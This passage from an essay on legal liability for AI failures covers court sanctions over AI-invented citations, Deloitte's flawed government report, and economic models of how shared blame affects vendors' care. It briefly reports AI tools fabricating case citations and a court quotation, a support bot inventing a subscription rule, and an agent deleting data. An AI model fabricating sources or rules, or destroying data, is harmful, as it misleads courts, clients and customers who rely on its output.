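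The evidence also conflicts on who submitted the corrected version. Wilner's order names K&L Gates, while Keech's statement names Copeland. Wilner didn't need to resolve this, or to establish which tool had failed, because he found that the lawyers at both firms had collectively acted in a manner "tantamount to bad faith". He rejected the briefs, refused the request for evidence, and held the firms jointly and severally liable for $31,100, with $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards the insurer's legal costs.

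Wilner didn't penalise any individual lawyer, because he considered their apologies sincere and their admissions complete. Their client didn't have to pay either, but she lost the chance to obtain the documents through this request. The insurer also bore part of the cost, since its lawyers had put their fees at nearly $25,000.

### Why a signature can't pass the duty to someone else

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a paper to a court certifies that its legal arguments are sound "to the best of that person's knowledge, information, and belief". The lawyer must have formed that belief after a reasonable inquiry.

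A lawyer can delegate the research but not this certification, because it is a statement about what the lawyer personally believes and why. Copeland had no reason to believe the citations were right, because he merely assumed that somebody had checked them. He would have had one if he had asked an associate to check every case and then discussed the results. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that a lawyer who signs a paper must apply their own judgement to it and can't leave this to a trusted colleague. The Court also held that the rule, as then written, allowed penalties only against the person who signed. Under a 1993 amendment, a law firm now normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations.

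The Linux kernel's sign-off rule works similarly for AI-generated code. A reviewer who clicks GitHub's "approve" button doesn't certify anything as specific, though a written statement of what they checked would come closer to a sign-off.

Such a statement would be fair only if the approver had time to make it true. Copeland explained that he had been preparing for a trial due to start on the day he filed the brief. His firm still had to pay, which seems reasonable because a senior lawyer can ask a colleague to take over. An overloaded code reviewer may not be able to do that, so Wilner's decision to make the firms pay rather than the individuals would suit that reviewer better.

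The duty to check is also easier to satisfy because lawyers can limit the damage by being honest early. Wilner contrasted the case with *United States v. Cohen* (2024), in which a defence lawyer voluntarily told the court that she couldn't verify citations in a colleague's brief, and the court did not find bad faith.

Clients can lose far more than Lacey did. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a federal judge in New York entered a default judgment against a company in February 2026, which means the other side won without a trial. The company's lawyer had repeatedly filed false citations, even after the court had questioned them. He said he had used AI tools to help check his citations, but using them didn't reduce his duty to read the cases. The company could presumably sue him, but would need to show that it might have won otherwise.

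### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Contracts can settle blame for a faulty document without a court. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

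Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department published a corrected version of the report in October 2025, which removed the false references and disclosed that Deloitte had used a system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed.

The department had licensed that system and hosted it in its own cloud account, but a faulty tool would have been a poor excuse for Deloitte, which had sold its expertise and could have looked up the references. The department didn't have to work out whether the model, the software around it or a consultant had invented them, because it had paid one firm for a finished report and that firm was the obvious one to ask for money.

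### Did a named signatory make the difference?

The cases differ in how many companies were involved and whether somebody had put their name to the work:

| Case | Companies with a direct part | Named signatory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Four | None | Railway recovered the data and changed its system, and the accounts mention no payment |
| Replit | Mainly one vendor | None | Replit accepted responsibility and promised a refund |
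| Amazon | One, as both vendor and user | None | Amazon blamed user error and added peer review |
| *Lacey* | Two law firms and the suppliers of their tools | Copeland | Both firms had to pay within 30 days |
| Deloitte | One consultancy and its customer | Deloitte, as the report's author | Deloitte repaid part of its fee |

In *Lacey*, the order determining who must pay came three weeks after the faulty brief. Nothing comparable has emerged from the PocketOS case. This gives some support to the idea that blame is settled faster when a named person signed the work than when several vendors were involved, because the person who signed can't avoid the first question by pointing to someone else.

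The Replit case, however, suggests that having a single vendor may have mattered more than having a signature. Replit had no signatory, yet its chief executive accepted responsibility within days. In *Lacey*, several lawyers blamed themselves, and Wilner held both firms responsible although only one had signed the brief.

Courts also have powers that customers lack. Wilner could demand sworn statements at three days' notice, reject the brief and order the firms to pay, while Crane could only post complaints and hire lawyers. If PocketOS could have obtained sworn statements from Anysphere, Anthropic and Railway within three days, that dispute might have moved quickly too. But lawsuits over software can be slow, as California's case against OpenAI may prove to be.

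False citations are also easier to judge. Anyone with access to a legal database can discover in minutes that a case doesn't exist, and a careful lawyer would have checked. It is much harder to decide how much of a database loss comes from an agent's choice, an unlimited token or a missing undo feature. A signature on PocketOS's project would have shown whom to question, but not how much each of these contributed to the loss.

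These cases are also a poor sample. They became public because a founder posted about a loss, employees spoke to a newspaper, a researcher checked some references or a court published an order. Companies that settle privately with their vendors leave no public record, and they may settle faster than the parties in these cases did. In the Replit and PocketOS cases, recovering the data also removed much of the reason to sue.

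Five or six cases that differ in so many ways can't show the effect of a signature alone. A better test would compare many similar software failures, some at companies that require a named person to certify each release and some at companies that don't, and measure how long it took to agree on who would pay. It would also need to record whether the person who signed deserved the blame, since a company can settle a dispute quickly by blaming the wrong person.

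## Whether shared blame makes vendors less careful

How the law divides a loss may also affect how often losses happen. If Vendor B expects to pay for only a small part of the damage its review agent helps cause, it has less reason to spend money preventing that damage.

### When a safety check pays for itself

Suppose Vendor B could make its agent test every change against the newest version of each library, as well as the version the project currently uses. If the new comparison library was already available, this check would have shown that the guard was necessary. The check costs €2,000 per customer per year. Without it, one customer in 18 loses €90,000 each year, so the check prevents an average loss of €5,000 per customer. It is clearly worth buying for everyone taken together. If Vendor B considers only its own money, however, it buys the check only if:

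*s × p × L > c*

Here *s* is Vendor B's share of the loss, *p* is the chance that somebody identifies Vendor B and makes it pay, *L* is the average harm the check prevents, and *c* is its cost. With these numbers, *s* × *p* must be greater than 2,000 ÷ 5,000, or 0.4. The table shows how much Vendor B saves in expected payments by buying the check:

| Vendor B's share | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.3 |
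|---|---|---|---|
| The whole loss | **€5,000** | **€3,500** | €1,500 |
| Half | **€2,500** | €1,750 | €750 |
| One third | €1,667 | €1,167 | €500 |

Only the savings in bold exceed the check's €2,000 cost. With an equal three-way split, the check costs Vendor B more than it saves, even if Vendor B is certain to be caught. When records are missing, this is true even if Vendor B's share is larger.

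A vendor can influence both numbers. *p* falls when a squash merge hides which agent removed the guard, or when nobody keeps the session log. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes an "accountability horizon", beyond which companies can see little of the supply chain because they have no contract with the parties there. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites a suggestion that some companies may create the problem of many hands on purpose. The condition shows how this could benefit them, since each additional party can lower *s* and make *p* harder to establish, but it isn't evidence that companies do this.

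A liability cap has a stronger effect than either. If Vendor B never owes more than €6,000 for a loss that one customer in 18 suffers, its average payment is at most €333 per customer. It would not buy the check even if it were solely to blame and always caught. The check would pay for itself only if the cap were above €36,000. Users who can sue Vendor B directly aren't bound by the cap, so their claims could restore some of the incentive to buy the check.

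### Free riding in teams

Economists studied this problem long before AI agents. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed free riding among people who share what they produce together. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out two assumptions behind the result: outsiders can observe only the team's total output, and the members' shares must add up to exactly that total.

These assumptions make it impossible to give every member full incentives. A member who bears the whole burden of their extra effort will put in the right amount only if they also receive its whole benefit. In a team of three, each member's pay would have to rise by €1 whenever output rose by €1. Total pay would then rise by €3, but the team would have only €1 more to share.

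The same arithmetic applies to losses. Suppose Vendor A, Vendor B and the photo company can each buy a check against a different fault. Each check costs €2,000 and prevents €5,000 of harm, and the three split every loss equally. Vendor B's total cost is then:

| | Vendor B buys its check | Vendor B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **The other two buy theirs** | €2,000 | €1,667 |
| **The other two don't** | €5,333 | €5,000 |

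Vendor B saves €333 by skipping its check, whatever the others do. The other vendors are in the same position, so nobody buys a check and each pays €5,000. If all of them had bought checks, each would have paid €2,000.

Holmstrom's solution is to have an outsider run a scheme in which the payments don't have to balance. For accidents, this could mean charging each party for all the harm it could have prevented. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) describes a similar rule under which the payments can exceed the victim's loss. In the original photo case, the total would be €270,000, as with the degree-of-responsibility scores. The extra €180,000 would probably have to go to the state, because users who received it would profit from losing their photos.

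### How a negligence rule helps

Holmstrom's problem arises because nobody can see how much effort each member made. In negligence cases, courts try to find out, and this is the main reason to doubt that shared blame makes vendors careless. Landes and Posner (1980) argued in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* that joint and several liability is close to efficient if a defendant who has paid can claim contributions from the others, but they assumed that courts have complete information.

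Kornhauser and Revesz explain the reasoning with two companies that dump waste in the same landfill. A company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If only one company is careless, joint and several liability makes it pay for all the additional damage, so it can't pass part of the bill to the careful one.

The three checks show how this works, assuming that reasonable care means buying them. Vendor B pays €2,000 if it buys its check. If it is the only company that doesn't, it owes the full €5,000 for the resulting harm. If nobody buys a check, the total harm is €15,000, and Vendor B's third is again €5,000. Buying the check therefore saves it €3,000 in either case, and the same is true for the other companies. Careless companies share losses only with each other, and any of them can avoid owing a share by taking care.

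Kornhauser and Revesz reach a different result for several liability. In their example, a careless company pays only in proportion to the waste it dumped, and the victim can't recover the careful company's share from anyone. Under that rule, Vendor B would owe €1,667 and skip the check. But this depends on how the court calculates the shares. A jury that divides a loss by fault should assign no share to careful parties, so the only careless party would owe the full loss even under several liability. The choice between the two rules then matters less, provided the jury judges fault correctly.

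The free-rider problem returns under strict liability, because a careful company still owes something. Kornhauser and Revesz find that strict liability leads to too little care in the landfill example under either rule for sharing the loss. The same problem could arise under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, whose effect on vendors' care will depend partly on whether national courts consider fault when companies later divide the damages.

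### When one check would have been enough

In the photo case, unlike the example of three separate faults, a single check by any of the three parties would have saved the photos. Once one party has bought a check, a second would cost €2,000 and prevent no further loss.

Shared blame can make vendors less careful even under a negligence rule. Suppose all three parties skip the check, and a court considers them equally careless. Each owes a third of €5,000, or €1,667, which is less than the cost of a check, so each can leave the job to somebody else and nobody does it. Kornhauser and Revesz avoid this problem by assuming that courts set the standard of care at the best level for society. In the photo case, a court would then expect the check from one party and excuse the other two.

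The obvious party to bear the loss is whoever can prevent it most cheaply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws this principle from the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law. If the photo company could have written a test with an unreadable file for €200 but didn't, it should bear the loss. But if Vendor B can build the check once and use it for every customer, Vendor B may be the better choice. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) studies when declaring a single person responsible solves a free-rider problem. The parties would need to know who is responsible before the loss occurs, or they could all still wait for each other to act.

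Holding one party responsible works less well for faults that only other parties can prevent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that if a rule leaves any of those parties without exposure to liability, that party has a reason to invest too little in prevention. In its example, a human supervisor is exposed for approving the last step, but the designer of the faulty part of the system is not. The photo company could reasonably bear the whole loss for skipping an obvious test, but it shouldn't bear the loss alone when Vendor B's agent fails in ways that no customer could detect.

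### Mistakes by courts and jurors

A negligence rule rewards care only if courts can recognise it. Suppose a court finds a careless vendor careless with probability *q*, but also wrongly finds a careful one careless with probability *f*. The benefit of buying the check is then:

*reduction in expected payment = (q − f) × L*

With *q* at 0.7 and *f* at 0.1, the check saves Vendor B €3,000 and is worth buying. If *f* rises to 0.35, it saves only €1,750, so Vendor B does better without it. Poor records can cause both kinds of error, because they help careless vendors escape blame and prevent careful ones from defending themselves.

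A court may also decide that reasonable care doesn't require the check, in which case Vendor B would owe nothing for skipping it. Even so, the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

How jurors divide fault can matter just as much. In one case in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, an AI system leaked a manuscript. Three mock jurors first gave 40 per cent of the fault to the company that ran the system, 35 per cent to its user, 15 per cent to the AI itself and 10 per cent to the victim. After learning that an AI can't bear legal fault, one juror moved the AI's whole share to the company, raising the company's to 55 per cent. Another cut the company's share to 30 per cent and gave more to the user and the victim. If a €2,000 check prevented €5,000 of harm, it would save the company €2,750 at a 55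 per cent share but only €1,500 at 30 per cent, so it would be worth buying only at the higher share.

In the study's data-loss case, a participant gave 65 per cent of the fault to the AI and none to the company behind it, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". If many jurors reason like this, vendors whose agents act more independently could receive less of the blame. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow exception that would apply joint and several liability to anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. Their participants rarely changed their findings of fault to trigger or avoid such a rule. The exception would help victims collect compensation, but it would not correct how jurors divide fault between companies.

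### When a company can't pay

A vendor with few assets has little to lose from a large claim. Its lack of assets can also make other companies less careful, which Kornhauser and Revesz call a "domino" effect.

Suppose two vendors are strictly liable in equal shares. Vendor A has no money and doesn't buy its check, which causes €5,000 of harm. Vendor B can prevent another €5,000 by spending €2,000. Assume for simplicity that these average losses are certain and that Vendor B has only one customer. Its total cost, if it can pay, is:

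| | Vendor B buys its check | Vendor B doesn't | Saving from the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Several liability** | €4,500 | €5,000 | €500 |
| **Joint and several liability** | €7,000 | €10,000 | €3,000 |

If Vendor B has plenty of money, joint and several liability gives it a much stronger reason to be careful. But if it has only €6,500, it loses everything under joint and several liability with or without the check, so it may as well skip the check. Under several liability, it can survive, and buying the check still saves it €500.

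Neither rule is therefore always better. Kornhauser and Revesz find the same under negligence when companies have limited assets. Joint and several liability is most useful against large, well-funded companies. It is less reliable for a start-up whose agent can destroy far more than the start-up is worth, unless the start-up must carry insurance.

### Four ways to assign the loss

A legislator who wanted vendors to take care could choose between at least four rules:

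| Who bears the loss | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any liable party can owe all of it (joint and several liability) | Solvent companies whose care a court can judge | A company with few assets may give up on care |
| Each party owes its own share (several liability) | Independent companies, with shares that follow fault | Small shares may not justify useful checks, and victims bear unpaid shares |
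| The coordinating agent's vendor, unless it proves otherwise | Chains in which one vendor's agent chose the others | The other vendors may face too little liability |
| The customer, who can negotiate with vendors | Large customers who can verify what they pay for | Most customers accept standard terms |

*The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* offers a way to choose between the first two. Economists generally favour joint and several liability when one party can monitor and control the others, as a principal contractor oversees subcontractors. Liability for separate shares may be better when the parties act independently. In the photo case, Vendor A and Vendor B had no control over each other, and the photo company was closest to a principal contractor. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Colorado's 2026 law divides fault between developers and deployers in certain AI discrimination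 cases.

The comparison with a principal contractor also supports Srinivasan's idea of a presumption against the coordinating agent's developer. If Vendor A's agent had hired Vendor B's agent, Vendor A would gain from choosing careful specialists and recording every handoff. But Vendor B would have a reason to be careful only if Vendor A could recover money from it, or at least stop using its agent.

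Making the customer pay can work well if bargaining is easy. Suppose the photo company bears the full €5,000 and offers Vendor B €3,000 to run the €2,000 check. Vendor B gains €1,000 and the photo company gains €2,000, so both should agree. This is an example of the Coase theorem, which holds that parties who can bargain without cost will reach an efficient arrangement no matter who is liable at first.

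In practice, the company would have to know that the check exists, confirm that Vendor B runs it, and persuade Vendor B to change its standard terms. Bargaining can also fail when the benefits are spread widely. If a €2,000 improvement would save each of 100 customers €50, it is worth €5,000 in total, but no single customer would pay for it.

### Economic models of AI supply chains

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this problem for a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The company first decides how much to spend on safety training, for example on data collection. It then negotiates a fee with each business, and the businesses decide how much safety training to add before they compete for customers.

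In the main version, only the businesses pay for accidents. The provider still has a reason to invest, because it can charge the businesses higher fees for a safer model. But it captures only part of the added value. If the businesses pay by subscription, its share equals its bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1 that has much the same effect as *s* in the condition for buying a check. For example, suppose the bargaining power and the parameter for how well the provider's safety data transfers to the businesses' tasks are both 0.5. While the businesses are also investing, the provider then invests about a quarter of the amount that would maximise the industry's profit.

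Competition between the businesses has the opposite effect. Each wants to cut its accident costs and win sales from the others, so they generally invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. Competition can still reduce total investment, because it leaves them with less profit to protect.

Tsoy finds a similar pattern when the provider is liable for accidents. This makes sense if the two sides can adjust their fees to reflect who will pay, and it suggests that changing who is liable may have less effect than expected. A minimum safety standard raises investment in the model, although a very strict one could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Using an earlier model that Tsoy cites, Laufer and colleagues found that weak safety regulation could backfire and reduce investment.

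These results come from equations, not observations of companies, and Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement. Tsoy also assumes that a single provider supplies the businesses, so the results fit the relationship between a model developer and Vendor B better than the one between Vendor A and Vendor B, who sell to the same customer and don't negotiate with each other.

### What happened when American states changed the rule

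Better evidence about behaviour comes from medicine. Many American states have limited joint and several liability, so researchers can compare accidents before and after these reforms. Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm*, used birth certificates from 1989 to 2001 to study how the reforms affected births. They counted only reforms that required a defendant to be at least 50 per cent responsible before a patient could recover full damages from that defendant.

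| | Reform of joint and several liability | Cap on damages for pain and suffering |
|---|---|---|
| **Preventable complications** | 13% lower | 6% higher |
| **Caesarean sections** | About 7% lower | About 5% higher |

Limiting joint and several liability therefore seems to have made doctors more careful. Currie and MacLeod explain this by describing a doctor's expected liability, in simplified form, as:

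*expected liability = λ × cost of the doctor's own errors + (1 − λ) × cost of others' errors*

Under the old rule, patients could recover damages from a hospital for a doctor's mistake, and a doctor could be liable for a nurse's mistake. This made λ less than 1. The reforms raised λ, so doctors' liability depended more on their own care.

This supports the worry that people take less care when others pay for their mistakes. But here joint and several liability weakened the link between being careless and paying for the harm, whereas in Kornhauser and Revesz's negligence model it preserved that link. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod's *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (2012) helps reconcile the two results. In their model, the rule's effect depends on whether courts can observe care and on how the parties' actions combine to cause harm. They also found that accidental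 deaths fell after states reformed the rule.

The photo company could be in the hospital's position, since it would probably pay users first and recover little from Vendor B. If the same effect occurs with AI agents, the right to a contribution matters as much as the rule that lets users recover everything from one party.

The evidence is fairly convincing for births. The reforms had no effect on complications that doctors can't prevent, such as breech births, which makes it less likely that a general improvement in health explains the result. Most of the laws covered all injuries, so legislators probably didn't pass them in response to trends in maternity care. Courts also struck down reforms in Illinois and Ohio as unconstitutional, which let the researchers see the effect of reversing them. A separate study by Iizuka, summarised in *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in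 obstetrics*, used hospital records from 1994 to 2007 and also found fewer preventable complications after reform of joint and several liability.

It is harder to know how much of this applies to software. States often adopted several reforms together, so the effects of each are hard to separate, particularly for caps. The caps limited awards for pain and suffering, whereas Vendor B's cap limits almost everything it owes. A vendor can also change an agent's behaviour for thousands of customers at once, while a doctor makes decisions about one patient at a time.

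### Reputation, insurance and regulation

Legal payments are only one reason for a vendor to be careful. Doctors rarely pay malpractice claims themselves, but they still seem to respond to liability. Currie and MacLeod point to the time and stress of a lawsuit and the threat to a doctor's reputation. A national database records every payment made on a doctor's behalf, and hospitals can search it. Vendors can settle with customers privately, so a company choosing a review agent may have no similar record to check.

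Customers do punish failures they can see. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how Cursor's customer service bot invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device. Many subscribers cancelled, and the chief executive apologised, issued refunds and promised to label AI-generated replies. The pressure evidently worked within days, without any court involvement.

If *R* is the profit a vendor would lose when customers learn that it caused a loss, and *r* is the average reduction in that lost profit from buying the check, the condition becomes:

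*s × p × L + r > c*

With an equal three-way split and *p* at 1, *r* only has to exceed about €333. With the €6,000 cap, it has to exceed €1,667. Since one customer in 18 suffers a loss, *R* would then have to be more than €30,000, which is five years of the photo company's fees. Losing one customer might not cost the vendor that much, but a public scandal that drove away several could.

Reputation gives vendors the most reason to be careful when everyone knows whose product failed, as with Cursor's bot. When several vendors edit the same code, customers may blame the wrong one or none. Missing records then weaken both reputation and liability, so neither reliably makes up for the other.

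Insurance can encourage care if careful vendors pay lower premiums, but it can remove the incentive if everyone pays the same. Currie and MacLeod note that doctors' premiums depend on their speciality and area, not their own record of claims. A vendor with similar insurance would save nothing by buying the check unless the insurer required it.

Regulators can require a check directly, without having to identify who caused each loss. Haykel discusses another option, in which companies receive immunity from liability in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. This might ensure that Vendor B ran every check on the auditor's list, but Vendor B would have no legal reason to look for other dangers.

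Haykel also considers funds that compensate victims without deciding who was at fault. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) cites the American vaccine injury fund, which pays about 60 per cent of its awards through settlements reached without a finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A fund could pay the photo users quickly, but if every vendor contributed the same amount, Vendor B would save nothing by being careful. A fund is therefore better as a supplement to liability than as a replacement.

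### When liability discourages logs and useful tools

*Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* points out that heavier liability can also increase accidents if it makes products that reduce risk more expensive or harder to obtain. A review agent is such a product. In the example with a penniless Vendor A, joint and several liability costs Vendor B €7,000 a year even if it buys the check, but the photo company pays only €6,000 a year in fees. Vendor B would have to raise its price or stop selling to customers like the photo company, who might then have no review agent.

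Customers' own care matters too. *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* suggests that people may take more precautions when they expect less compensation. A photo company that could recover every loss from Vendor B would have less reason to keep backups or test unreadable files. This is a good reason to leave customers with part of the loss, but not to cap liability as low as many vendors' terms do.

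Logging presents a more specific problem because the vendor often controls the evidence against it. Suppose Vendor B hasn't bought the check, and keeping its session logs would raise *p* from 0.3 to 0.9. Keeping the logs would add €3,000 to its expected payments for each customer if it bears the whole loss, compared with €1,000 if it bears a third. Increasing its share also gives it a stronger reason to delete the logs. *Governing AI Agents* identifies a related danger in rules that depend on control, since a company could avoid liability by failing to control its AI systems.

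A careful vendor has the opposite incentive, because its logs can show that it ran the check. The law can strengthen the incentive to keep logs by shifting the burden of proof. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* proposes borrowing from the American Superfund scheme for cleaning up polluted land. According to the paper, each contributor under that scheme is liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. Under a similar rule for agents, a vendor that should have kept a session log but can't produce it could be presumed careless. Deleting the log would then raise *p* instead of lowering it, and Vendor B would do better to keep the log and buy the check.
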